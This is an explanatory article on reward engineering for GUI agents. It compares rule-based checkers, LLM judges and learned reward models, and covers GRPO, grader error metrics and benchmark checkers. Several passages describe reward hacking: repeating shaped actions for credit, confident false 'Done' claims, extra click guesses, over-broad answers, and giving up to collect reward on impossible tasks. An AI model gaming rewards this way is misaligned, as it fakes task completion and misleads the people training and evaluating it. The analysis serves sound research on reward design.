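# Reward engineering for GUI agents: rule-based checks, LLM judges and learned reward models compared

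## What a reward must do for a screen-operating agent, and the three ways to compute it

A GUI agent, or computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out instructions by operating software through its graphical user interface. It looks at the screen, then clicks, types and scrolls as a person would. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt at a task, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable. Reward engineering is the design of that score.

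The survey *GUI Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces screen automation back to the 1990s, when scripts replayed recorded clicks and failed when a button moved. From about 2015, researchers trained small neural networks by trial and error on toy web pages, but the networks had little success on pages they had not seen before. Since 2023, models that take in both images and text have been able to read unfamiliar windows. Working through the screen is attractive because it lets agents operate the large amount of business software that has no programming interface.

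The running example is the instruction "mark the March invoice for client Lowell as paid in the spreadsheet and save a PDF of it in Documents". The agent receives this instruction and a screenshot. It writes a line or two of reasoning, picks an action such as a double-click at certain coordinates, and receives a new screenshot. It repeats this cycle until it declares the job finished or reaches the step limit. The record of one attempt (instruction, screenshots, reasoning and actions, in order) is a trajectory, or run. The policy is the model that picks the actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has seen and done so far.

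Imitation, which trains the policy to copy recorded human runs, is a normal first stage. But the recordings cover only one version of each program, and a single wrong click can put the agent on a screen that no demonstrator visited. Hu and colleagues add that an agent trained only by imitation cannot do better than the person it copies. Reinforcement learning loosens both limits, but it requires a way to tell which attempts were good.

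### Software keeps no score

A board game ends with a result that a program learning the game can read, but office software has no equivalent. After an agent exports a PDF, there is a changed spreadsheet and perhaps a new file in a folder, and neither is marked to show that the request was fulfilled. Hu and colleagues emphasize the objective traces that software leaves behind, such as a new web address, an altered page structure or a database entry. Hand-written checks depend on these traces, but somebody still has to decide, for each instruction, which traces amount to success.

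The Lowell invoice task has more conditions than its instruction suggests. The status cell in the right row must read "paid", and the program must have saved that change to disk. A PDF must exist in Documents, and it must show only the March invoice, not the whole workbook, although "a PDF of it" could mean either. The February invoice should be unchanged.

Researchers who collect human verdicts on agent runs define success differently. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) asks, "would a reasonable user consider the task done?" By that standard, rounding $5.95 to $6 is acceptable, but adding a warranty that nobody ordered is not. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Youtu-Agent team, requires a final state that matches the instruction and no side effects that someone would have to repair, but it allows redundant clicks. *OSReward*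 (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about evidence and fails any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment, even if the answer is right. An agent asked whether Lowell had paid would therefore fail if it answered "yes" without opening the spreadsheet. Accuracy figures from these three sources thus measure agreement with somewhat different definitions of success.

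### The screen shows part of the state

*A Survey on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Huang, 2025) defines the possible states of the agent's world as all possible screen captures. This is convenient but leaves out too much for grading. Hu and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice in which the agent sees only part of the true situation. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a surface state, which screenshots capture, from a latent state of files, settings and background processes, which screenshots may miss.

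The Lowell task has plenty of latent state. A spreadsheet window can look almost identical before and after a save, and an export dialog that closes without an error does not show which pages went into the PDF. *PRORE* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler case, in which an agent was told to take two photos. The screenshots of its run lacked the decisive evidence, so even a human reading them could not have told whether it had succeeded. In a case from *CUARewardBench*, an agent correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB in the editor GIMP, but no screenshot showed the file size.

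That benchmark's developers examined 53 wrong verdicts by a vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) and attributed only one to missing evidence. The other 52 came from faulty reasoning, misread screenshots or actions, and gaps in its knowledge of the software. The sample is small and covers only desktop runs of under 25 steps, so the share may well differ elsewhere. Still, it suggests that hidden state is a hard limit on some tasks but causes few errors overall.

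### Late and rare success

The reward usually comes at the end of a run. Hu and colleagues describe the typical arrangement as +1 on completion and zero at every earlier step, over runs of 50 to 200 steps. Rosset and colleagues give a wider range, from a handful of steps for filling in a form to hundreds for a multi-stage job. Longer runs are also more likely to fail. An agent that chooses correctly 98% of the time gets through fifty steps without a slip in only 36% of attempts, if slips are independent. Some slips are recoverable, so the true success rate is higher. Hu and colleagues also report that one step in a live interface takes half a second to two seconds, so a hundred-step failure takes up to three minutes and twenty seconds.

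Their formula for an ideal reward has a term for the end of the run and a term for the road there:

R(s, a) = 1[task completed] + λ · φ(s, a, g)

Here s is the current state, a the action and g the goal. The bracket equals 1 at the step where the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. The function φ, the dense shaping term, gives partial credit for progress, such as opening the right spreadsheet, and λ sets how much that credit counts. A score given at the end for the whole run is called an outcome reward, and a score for an individual step or subgoal is called a process reward. If λ is zero, the agent may go thousands of steps without any feedback. If the shaping credit is too generous, the agent can collect reward by opening the spreadsheet over and over. This is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the task as intended. The formula uses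 the bracket's true value, but in practice a grader has to estimate it and can be wrong.

Training then has to turn rewards into changes in the policy. The dominant method for GUI agents is GRPO, group relative policy optimization. The agent attempts the same task G times, and each attempt i receives an advantage, its reward measured against the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ their standard deviation, computed with a division by G. Older methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict how well the agent should do from each situation. GRPO uses the other attempts as the yardstick and so does without that network, which can save a good deal of memory.

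If the agent tries the Lowell task eight times and succeeds once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. (Code that divides by G − 1 gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The update makes the actions in the successful run more probable and those in the failures slightly less probable. A clip limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and a penalty keeps the policy near its starting model. With four successes in eight, the advantages would be +1 and −1. In general, if a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is larger when successes are rarer.

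If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group gives no signal. The same happens if all eight succeed. An agent that succeeds one time in eight will produce an all-failure group about 34% of the time, and more often if the same average combines some easy tasks with some very hard ones. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open agents, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, under four different sources of reward and measured similar success rates, averaging between 10% and 21% on held-out Chrome tasks. The agents mostly did better on the tasks they trained on. Hu and colleagues report that the developers of the UI-TARS agents handle all-failure groups by keeping a store of earlier successes and drawing on it when a whole batch scores zero.

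Wan and colleagues use a form of GRPO that gives every step of a run the same advantage. If the one successful Lowell run included four steps in the wrong folder, those steps also get +2.65. Over many groups, the credit for useless steps should cancel out because they appear in failed runs too, but this takes a long time when few runs succeed.

The same calculation applies when the grader makes a mistake. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but the grader accepts one because the agent ended with a confident "Done". This false success receives +2.65, the same as a lone real success would. Rejecting a good run does less harm when successes are rare. If the grader rejects the only good run and accepts no others, the group produces no update and some computing time is wasted. But if it also accepts a bad run in that group, the good run gets −0.38 and the policy moves away from correct behaviour.

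### Counting a grader's mistakes

Several error measures are in use, and they answer different questions. Suppose a grader has scored 100 runs for which human verdicts exist:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Run truly failed | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Success recall is the share of truly successful runs that the grader accepts (18 of 20, or 90%). Fail recall, which some papers call specificity, is the share of truly failed runs that it rejects (68 of 80, or 85%). Precision is the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded (18 of 30, or 60%). Negative predictive value is the share of rejected runs that truly failed (68 of 70, or 97%). Many papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and success recall, which is 72% here.

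Plain accuracy is 86%, but a grader that rejected every run would score 80%. Sun and colleagues had the same problem on the hard subset of their benchmark, where 70% of the runs are failures. The best model they tested reached 69.7% accuracy, about the same as rejecting every run. They therefore also report balanced accuracy, the mean of recall on successful runs and recall on failed runs. A grader that rejects everything scores 50% on this measure, whatever the share of failures.

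Cohen's κ corrects for chance in another way. It compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ that two graders would reach if each kept its own rate of acceptance but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the table, pₒ is 0.86. The humans accept 20% of runs and the grader accepts 30%, so chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, and κ is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.63. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rosset and colleagues cite a κ of 0.70 for the automatic evaluator of WebVoyager, a web-agent project, with 85.3% agreement with human annotators. This κ is higher than the table's despite slightly lower raw agreement, because a more even mix of verdicts lowers chance agreement.

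To judge a grader, a trainer needs its recall on successes (the share it accepts), its recall on failures (the share it rejects) and an estimate of how often the agent succeeds. The trainer can calculate precision from these three numbers. *CUARewardBench* puts precision and negative predictive value first, because a trainer can make up for discarded runs by sampling more, while wrong rewards damage the training itself. That reasoning is sound, but both measures depend on the agent's success rate as well as on the grader. The best single model in the benchmark accepted 77.0% of successes and rejected 83.5% of failures, for a precision of 82.9% on a set split almost evenly between the two. With the same recalls and an agent that succeeds one time in eight, precision would fall to 40%, so three in five of the runs that training reinforces would be failures. The recalls vary less from one agent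 to another, though they too shift if the new agent's failures are harder to spot.

### Rules, learned rewards and judges

Hu and colleagues arrange the ways of computing a reward as a pyramid. Rule-based rewards form the base and compare file contents, page structure or click positions with fixed conditions. Learned rewards are in the middle. They are more flexible than rules and can supply dense feedback. Large language models acting as judges are at the apex, where a general-purpose model reads the run and grades it. Methods higher in the pyramid are more general but less accurate. A script for the Lowell invoice can read the status cell exactly, but it is useless for the next task until someone rewrites it. A judge can grade "make this slide less crowded", for which no script exists, but it can also report success when the agent has failed.

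These three categories work as a first overview, but the survey does not apply them consistently. Its figure puts learned rewards in the middle, while its list of contributions puts them last, after rules and judges. GUI-G², a method that scores a click with a Gaussian curve centred on the correct button, appears under both rules and learned rewards. The survey counts it as learned because the curve's width adapts to the size of the button, but that width is set by a formula. The survey discusses the grader of WebRL, a training system for web agents, under judges, although the grader has trained parameters.

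Other researchers distinguish only two kinds of reward. Dai and colleagues divide existing rewards into rule-based and LLM-based, and Cui and colleagues divide them into rules and LLM-as-a-judge. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) names state-checking and LLM-as-judge as the two mainstream options. Wan and colleagues contrast rule-based with model-based evaluation and call their own system a judge, although it runs on a 9-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned. *CUARewardBench*, by contrast, uses "reward model" even for off-the-shelf models that are only prompted.

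Researchers also disagree about how accurate rule-based checks are. Dai and colleagues consider hand-written checks highly accurate and object only to the labour of writing them. Wan and colleagues say that rules often don't match what people meant and become outdated when an application changes. The survey's two versions also differ, with one calling rule-based feedback "uncheat-able" and the other treating it as a task-specific approximation that an agent may still game.

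Classifying graders by how they were made, as the definitions below do, is more useful because that determines where their errors come from and what a developer can do about them. A *checker* is a program, written by hand or generated, that tests the resulting state or an action against fixed conditions. It fails where its author did not foresee something, and a developer fixes it by editing the program. A *judge* is a general-purpose language or vision-language model that has been prompted, but not trained, to grade runs. A developer can change its prompt, the evidence it receives or the model itself. A *reward model* is trained on labelled examples of grading. It learns the mistakes in those labels and may do badly on kinds of runs missing from the examples, so improving it generally requires new data. Here, *grader* refers to all three.

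By this test, the Gaussian click reward is a checker, while WebRL's grader and the fine-tuned version of SeekJudge are reward models, despite the latter's name. Wan and colleagues also ran SeekJudge on unmodified DeepSeek and Gemini models. That version is a judge, or very nearly one, although a small fitted regression still combines its seven separate scores into one. Each of the three kinds can give outcome or process rewards. For the Lowell task, a checker could test the final files or the position of a single click, and a judge or a reward model could grade the whole run or just the step in which the agent chose a row.

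## Scoring single clicks and keystrokes by rule

A checker can use a recorded demonstration to score a single action without running the application. For each step, the demonstration stores the goal, a screenshot and the action a person took next. The policy proposes several actions for the same screenshot, and the checker compares each one with the recorded action to produce the rewards for GRPO.

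### Format, action type, text and position

Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model, with a sum of three terms:

R = R_type + R_click + R_format

Each term is 1 or 0. R_type is 1 if the model names the same kind of action as the recording: click, scroll, go back, open an app or enter text. R_click is 1 if the predicted point lies inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle around the button or link in the screenshot. R_format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. No term scores the content of typed text, because the answer has no field for it. The training set had only 136 mobile tasks, all of which the untrained model had got wrong.

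Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, added a term for text and weighted the parts:

R = 0.2 · R_format + 0.8 · (R_type + R_click + R_text)

R_text is 1 if the F1 score between the typed text and the recorded text is above 0.5. That threshold is loose. If the score counts shared words, an agent that searches for "Lowell April invoice" instead of "Lowell March invoice" scores 0.67 and gets full credit, although it will open the wrong document.

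The format term matters mainly at the start of training. Luo and colleagues found that the model learned the format early. Once every answer in a group has the right format, the term adds the same amount to each, and GRPO subtracts it out. Raising the term's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered the average score on two sets of multi-step mobile tasks from 49.75 to 46.48.

Rewarding written reasoning can also make clicks less accurate. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, measured 93.3% click accuracy for a model that answered directly and 88.7% for one that reasoned first. But Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, found that models trained without reasoning were much worse at choosing what kind of action to take. As a compromise, they reward reasoning during click training only if the click lands in the box, and give the most credit to reasoning of 120 to 200 characters.

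### Near misses and far misses

Under the hit-or-miss rule, a click one pixel outside the box scores the same as a click in the far corner of the screen. If all the proposals in a group miss, the group gives no training signal, even if some came close. Lian and colleagues estimated that 19% to 38% of their training samples would have been wasted this way during the first pass through the data.

Suppose the export dialog in the Lowell task has a Save button 100 pixels wide and 40 tall, with its centre at (1000, 600). Its bounding box then runs from 950 to 1050 horizontally and from 580 to 620 vertically.

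Lian and colleagues replaced the flat score inside the box with one that rises towards the centre:

R = 1 + exp(−4d²) inside the box, 0 outside

d = max( |x − cₓ| / (w/2), |y − c_y| / (h/2) )

Here (cₓ, c_y) is the centre of the box, and w and h are its width and height, so d is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. The reward falls from 2 at the centre to about 1.02 at the edge, and is zero outside the box. This favours clicks with a margin for error. It also gives a signal when every proposal in a group hits, but gives none when every proposal misses. In that case, Lian and colleagues crop the screenshot to 60% of its width and height, keeping the target in view, and let the model try again, up to four attempts in all.

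Tang and colleagues extended the reward beyond the box. Their model predicts a whole rectangle, and the reward has two parts. The point reward depends on how far the predicted centre is from the true one, horizontally (Δx) and vertically (Δy):

R_point = exp( −½ [ (Δx/σₓ)² + (Δy/σ_y)² ] ), with σₓ = 0.5w and σ_y = 0.5h

Because the spread σ grows with the target, an error of 20 pixels costs more on a small icon than on a wide panel. With a fixed spread for all targets, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 87.8%. The coverage reward treats the predicted and true rectangles as two bell-shaped distributions and measures their overlap:

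R_coverage = exp( −⅛ ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ − ½ ln[ det Σ / √(det Σₚ · det Σₜ) ] )

Δ is the offset between the centres, Σₚ and Σₜ describe the spread of the predicted and true rectangles, and Σ is the average of Σₚ and Σₜ. The first term penalises distance, and the second penalises a wrong size or shape. The total reward is the sum of the point and coverage parts.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *InfiGUI-G1*, were concerned with a different kind of error. A model told to "use the camera to search for an object" may click the Camera icon with perfect aim when it needed Google Lens. If it is confident, all its attempts will hit Camera and it will never stumble on the right icon. Their model therefore proposes N candidate points in one answer, and its reward is an efficiency η = U/C, utility divided by cost. Utility is +1 if any candidate lies in the box and −1 otherwise. Cost is the geometric mean of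 the effort of proposing N points and the effort of checking them in order until one is right. If the first correct candidate is in position k,

R = 1/√(N·k) on success, and R = −1/N if all N miss.

The table gives the scores for four clicks on the Save button. The GUI-G² scores are for a model that predicts a rectangle of the right size, and the InfiGUI-G1 scores are for a single candidate and leave out the format point.

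| Click | Hit-or-miss | UI-AGILE | GUI-G² | InfiGUI-G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (1000, 600) | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Just inside the edge (1049, 600) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 1 |
| One pixel outside (1051, 600) | 0 | 0 | 1.47 | −1 |
| Far miss (1300, 600) | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | −1 |

Only GUI-G² scores a near miss higher than a far one. In a group of one near miss and seven equally far ones, the near miss gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success, and training pulls the model towards the button. However, the rewards for a click that works and a click that does nothing differ by only 0.03. Distance is also a poor measure of a click's consequences. If a Cancel button of the same size sits 110 pixels to the side of Save, a perfect click on Cancel earns about 0.63 out of 2. The pull also has a limited range, since the total reward at 600 pixels is around 0.00000002.

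InfiGUI-G1's reward gives near and far misses the same score, but it gives credit for a correct second guess. With two guesses, the model gets 0.71 if the first is right, 0.5 if only the second is right and −0.5 if both miss. This creates a loophole for a model whose first guess is right less than about 63% of the time. It gains on average by adding even a worthless second guess, because doing so halves the penalty for failure. Liu and colleagues close part of the loophole by setting the reward to −1 when any three guesses lie nearly on a line, which stops the model from sweeping across the screen. Without that penalty, their 7-billion-parameter model produced 8.2 guesses per instruction, and the accuracy of its first guess fell from 51.9% to 37.0%.

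### What the rewards gained

Researchers test this skill, called grounding, on screenshots paired with short instructions. ScreenSpot-v2 covers ordinary mobile, desktop and web screens. The harder ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 targets on high-resolution screens of professional software.

| Model | Date | ScreenSpot-Pro | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-R1-3B | March 2025 | 17.8% | 11.8%, same model untrained |
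| GUI-R1-3B | April 2025 | 25.2% | 13.8%, same model after imitation on the same data |
| UI-AGILE-7B | July 2025 | 44.0% | 24.5%, same model untrained |
| GUI-G²-7B | July 2025 | 47.5% | 26.8%, same model untrained |
| InfiGUI-G1-7B | August 2025 | 51.9% | 47.6%, hit-or-miss reward on the same data |

The first two rows are good evidence that a simple rule can teach clicking from little data. Training the UI-R1 base model to imitate 500 ScreenSpot examples slightly lowered its ScreenSpot-Pro score, to 10.8%. The later rows are weaker evidence about the shape of the reward, because only the last compares two rewards on the same data. Liu and colleagues found the largest relative gain on targets that the untrained model had missed in all 16 attempts, where accuracy rose from 10.8% to 17.4%.

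Tang and colleagues compared rewards on ScreenSpot-v2. Hit-or-miss training reached 87.4%, a Gaussian reward restricted to the inside of the box reached 88.4%, and the full version, which also gives credit for misses, reached 93.3%. This suggests that most of the gain comes from giving credit for misses. However, their hit-or-miss baseline was weak, because the same model scored 88.8% before any training. Liu and colleagues started from that model, and their hit-or-miss version reached 92.5%. The two teams used different data and training settings, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the Gaussian reward's advantage over a well-tuned hit-or-miss reward may be closer to one point than six. A one-point difference means little here, since Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, found that changing only the random seed of a training run can move ScreenSpot-v2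 accuracy by up to 2.6 points.

Newer models have surpassed all of these scores. In May, *GUI-C²* (2026) still reported 50.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro for a 7-billion-parameter model. In October, *Learn from Move* (2026) reported 56.4% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B after conventional click training and 58.1% when the model could see its cursor and correct its position. The same month, *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reported 81.15% for Qwen3.8-27B, trained by reinforcement learning to zoom in before answering. That model scored about 69% before this training, well above every 2025 result in the table. Larger base models and zooming in seem to have mattered more than the shape of the reward around the button.

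### Correct actions that the recording lacks

All these rewards treat one recorded target as the only right answer. Yuan and colleagues tested this assumption by executing the clicks of three strong models on two live web applications and counting a click as correct if it had the same effect as clicking the annotated target. Of the clicks that the box rule rejected, about one in five were correct on Gitea, a code-hosting site, and about one in three on an online shop. Most of these clicks involved duplicates, such as a product's picture and title linking to the same page. The problem is largely confined to the web. In a human audit of rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, 14.4% of those on web pages were correct, compared with about 1% on mobile and desktop screens.

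Yuan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward that credited such clicks, and found no stable gain across three seeds and four test sets. The models trained with plain boxes already reached the right outcome on every held-out item with an exact duplicate. For single clicks, then, the box rule distorts measurement more than it harms learning, at least at that size.

Longer tasks offer more valid alternatives to the recorded actions. If the person who recorded the Lowell task saved the spreadsheet through the File menu, an agent that presses Ctrl+S at that point scores zero for doing the same thing. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this partial verifiability. A match with the recorded action is reliable evidence of a valid step, but a mismatch may be either a mistake or a different valid step, and GRPO pushes the policy away from both.

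The first half of that definition holds only if the matching is exact, and it often isn't. Many recordings store only the point a person clicked, not a box around the target, so checkers accept any click within a certain distance of that point. *Android in the Wild* (2023), a dataset of recorded phone use, set the tolerance at 14% of the screen, and later evaluations copied it. The training reward in *MAGA* (2026) is stricter, allowing a click to be off by 7% of the screen's shorter side, but that is still 75 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 display. If spreadsheet rows are 20 pixels tall, a click on any of the three rows above Lowell's or the three below it would pass.

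### From correct steps to finished tasks

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that connects step accuracy with task success. It assumes that a run fails only if at least one step was invalid, and that the agent never reaches a screen absent from the recordings:

success rate ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps. C measures how much more often the agent visits some screen than the recordings do, and is at least 1. M is the average probability that the agent takes the recorded action, and η is the probability that it takes a valid action nobody recorded. For a 15-step task with C = 1, M = 0.90 and η = 0.08, the bound guarantees that the agent succeeds at least 70% of the time. If η is zero, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. The match rate is 90% in both cases, so a trainer who sees only that rate cannot distinguish them.

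Their remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting model, which limits changes in both C and η, and to weaken the push away from actions that don't match. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.2 points higher than its base model on AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in live Android apps, without live training. Training also included new reasoning data and a revised imitation stage, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain. The result shows that training on recordings can improve live performance.

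Step scores can mislead in either direction. UI-AGILE-7B chose the right action in 60.6% of steps on a mobile benchmark when given only the overall goal. If errors were independent, it would match an entire ten-step recording 0.7% of the time. Its true success rate would be higher, because an agent can take another route or undo a mistake. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent whose measured success rose from 12% to 36% when its developers evaluated it online. *UItron* (2025) attributes better results in live tests to agents being able to recover from errors, whereas one mismatch on a recording fails the whole task.

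The best evidence for step scores comes from *OpenCUA* (2025), whose offline benchmark lists several acceptable actions for each step. Models with higher step accuracy on its 100 tasks also tended to succeed more often in live tasks when limited to 15 steps, which leaves little time to recover from mistakes. This supports using step accuracy to compare models more strongly than it supports using it as a reward, because a correlation across models may not hold once training optimises the step score directly.

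Overestimates are more dangerous, and details of the scoring code can cause them. *Bel* (2026) examines the evaluation script of GUI-R1, which leaves out steps that have neither a click target nor text, such as going back, waiting, pressing a key or stopping. The script also doesn't check the action type when it scores a position, so a point close enough to the recorded one counts as correct even if the agent declares the task finished there instead of clicking. In the Lowell task, an agent that stopped at the Save button instead of clicking it would get credit for the step without saving the PDF to Documents.

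## Writing a program that checks whether the whole task was done

A final-state checker examines what the agent left on the computer, regardless of the steps it took, so saving with Ctrl+S earns the same reward as saving through the File menu. But the developer must control the computer before and after the run and decide in advance what a finished task looks like.

### From instruction to test

The first step is to start every attempt from the same state. For the Lowell task, this could be a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a developer can save and restore in full) with a known workbook and no PDFs in Documents. If a PDF from an earlier attempt is still there, an agent that does nothing may get credit for it.

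Next, the developer lists the conditions for success and decides where the program will check each one. The program should read the status cell from the workbook file, because the window can look the same whether or not the agent saved. It can identify the invoice from the text inside the PDF. For other tasks, the evidence may be a database row (for a sent text message), a system setting (whether Wi-Fi is on), the structure or address of a web page, or the agent's final answer to a question. The developer then adds the condition that every other cell in the workbook must stay the same. After the test, the machine returns to its starting state for the next attempt.

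```
SETUP
  restore the virtual machine from its snapshot
  copy invoices.xlsx into Documents and open it
  before   = cells of invoices.xlsx
  old_pdfs = PDF files in Documents

CHECK (after the agent stops)
  after     = cells of invoices.xlsx, as saved on disk
  target    = status cell in the row for Lowell, March
  paid      = lowercase(trim(after[target])) == "paid"
  untouched = all cells except target are equal in before and after
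  exported  = some PDF in Documents that is not in old_pdfs contains
              the March invoice number and no other invoice number
  reward    = 1 if paid and untouched and exported, else 0

RESET
  discard the virtual machine
```

Even this short program settles several questions the instruction left open. It accepts "Paid" with a capital letter. If the workbook has a "date paid" column, a careful bookkeeper would fill it in, and the check would reject the run for changing another cell. An agent that turns the whole sheet green passes, because the check compares only values. The PDF passes whether it shows the invoice as paid or still due.

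The program also needs to handle its own failures. If the checker crashes because the machine was slow to respond, a score of 0 penalises the agent for something it didn't do. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, the checkers raise an error in such cases instead of recording a zero. If the agent caused the crash, for example by deleting the workbook, the checker must still record a zero.

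### OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes checks of this kind for 369 desktop tasks. Each task has a configuration file that lists a snapshot, the files to download and the programs to open. After the agent stops, the system may save open files or bring a window to the front. A getter function then fetches the evidence and an evaluator function tests it. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks whether any belong to Amazon. Some programs make their state hard to reach. For the mail program Thunderbird, the team had to decrypt account information. If the system saves a workbook before testing it, an agent that made the right edit but forgot to save will pass.

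*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting site GitLab. For tasks that ask a question, the checker tests whether the agent's answer matches a reference exactly, contains it, or has the same meaning, with GPT-4 acting as the judge in the last case. For tasks that require an action, a locator fetches the relevant content through a database query, an API call or a script on the page, and the checker looks for keywords in it. For example, if the task is to ask the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the newest post's URL must contain "/f/nyc" and its text must contain "a car in NYC".

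Keyword tests can reject correct work and accept incorrect work. A post about "a car in New York" fails when its wording doesn't match the expected keywords. An agent that has to find one customer's name and email address passes if it lists every customer, because the list includes the right one. *TimeWarp* adds a test for strings that must not appear, and matches whole words so that "10" does not match "100".

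WebArena Verified, a later revision of WebArena, inspects the requests that the browser sent to the site. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that custom checks in the original style had passed some runs with formatting errors or invented answers, which the network record revealed. But requiring a particular request also dictates part of how the agent does the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) kept the older outcome checks because its agent uses the sites' APIs and never sends the expected browser request. This matters less for a GUI agent, which does everything through the browser.

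*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie et al., 2024) provides 116 task templates for 20 Android apps. For a task that involves sending a text message, the setup code empties the phone's message database, the test looks for a row with the right phone number and message, and the clean-up code empties the database again. The checkers read files, databases and settings through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool with access to the whole device. When stored state is impractical to inspect, as with a timer, they read the interface elements on the screen.

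Each run draws new names, numbers and dates, so one checker can serve an unlimited number of training tasks. The checker must then work for every draw, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that no automatic procedure confirms that every random task is feasible. Six volunteers found more than 30 bugs while the benchmark was in development. The draw also affects the score. One agent's success rate ranged from 26.3% to 33.2% over three random seeds. The best agent in 2024 completed 30.6% of the tasks, and the system in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) completed 100%.

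OSWorld and WebArena both include impossible tasks and reward the agent for declaring them impossible. OSWorld has 30 such tasks out of 369, so an agent that gave up on everything would score 8.1%, more than most of the models that Xie and colleagues tested. GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible WebArena tasks when the prompt told it to stop if it believed a task was impossible. Agents need some impossible tasks to learn when to stop, but a weak agent may find it easier to earn rewards by giving up than by completing tasks.

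### Long tasks and partial scores

By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was passing 83.5% of the tasks in a corrected version of OSWorld. In June, the benchmark's developer, XLANG Lab, published *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to read the company's policy, gather receipts from email and charges from a bank account, and react to a message that arrives while it works.

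Tasks have 27.25 checkpoints on average. The checkers test all of them against the final state, so the agent can meet them in any order. Programs grade most checkpoints, but some need a model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email suits its context. The model-graded checkpoints account for 11.53% of the total score, and for no more than half the score in any task. The choice of grading model may matter. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-Plus as both the agent and the grader of these checkpoints.

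Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is instead the average share of credit earned across all tasks. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

| Agent (best setting) | Full pass | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
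| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit but well behind it on finished tasks. With this many checkpoints, the two measures will inevitably differ somewhat. An agent that passed each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints 95% of the time, independently, would have a partial score of 95% but finish only 25% of its tasks. None of the models that XLANG Lab plotted by task length fully passed any task longer than 163 minutes, although their partial scores stayed high.

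The expense claim may be worth nothing to the person who filed it if 26 details are correct but the account code is wrong. In training, however, partial credit can provide a signal even when every attempt in a group fails. It can also reward an agent for doing nothing. If the Lowell reward were the share of its three conditions met, an agent that did nothing would score one third because it left the other cells untouched. It is safer to treat conditions about what must not change as requirements for any reward.

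### What rules can and cannot verify

A rule can verify anything that the software stores and the developer can specify in advance, such as a cell's value, a file's contents, a sent message, a changed setting or an exact answer. It can also catch errors that are hard to see on the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026), a system for generating desktop tasks and their checkers, gives the example of an agent that typed "alpha beta" into one spreadsheet cell when each word needed its own cell. The two results look almost alike on the screen, but the workbook file records what each cell contains.

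Ambiguous instructions are harder to check, because a rule accepts only the reading its author had in mind. People completed 78% of a sample of WebArena tasks and 80% of AndroidWorld tasks. Rawles and colleagues attribute most human errors on AndroidWorld to misinterpretation or small slips, such as a wrong file extension. Some of these failed runs would probably have satisfied whoever gave the instruction. *OSWorld 2.0* partly addresses missing information by providing a simulated user whom the agent can ask.

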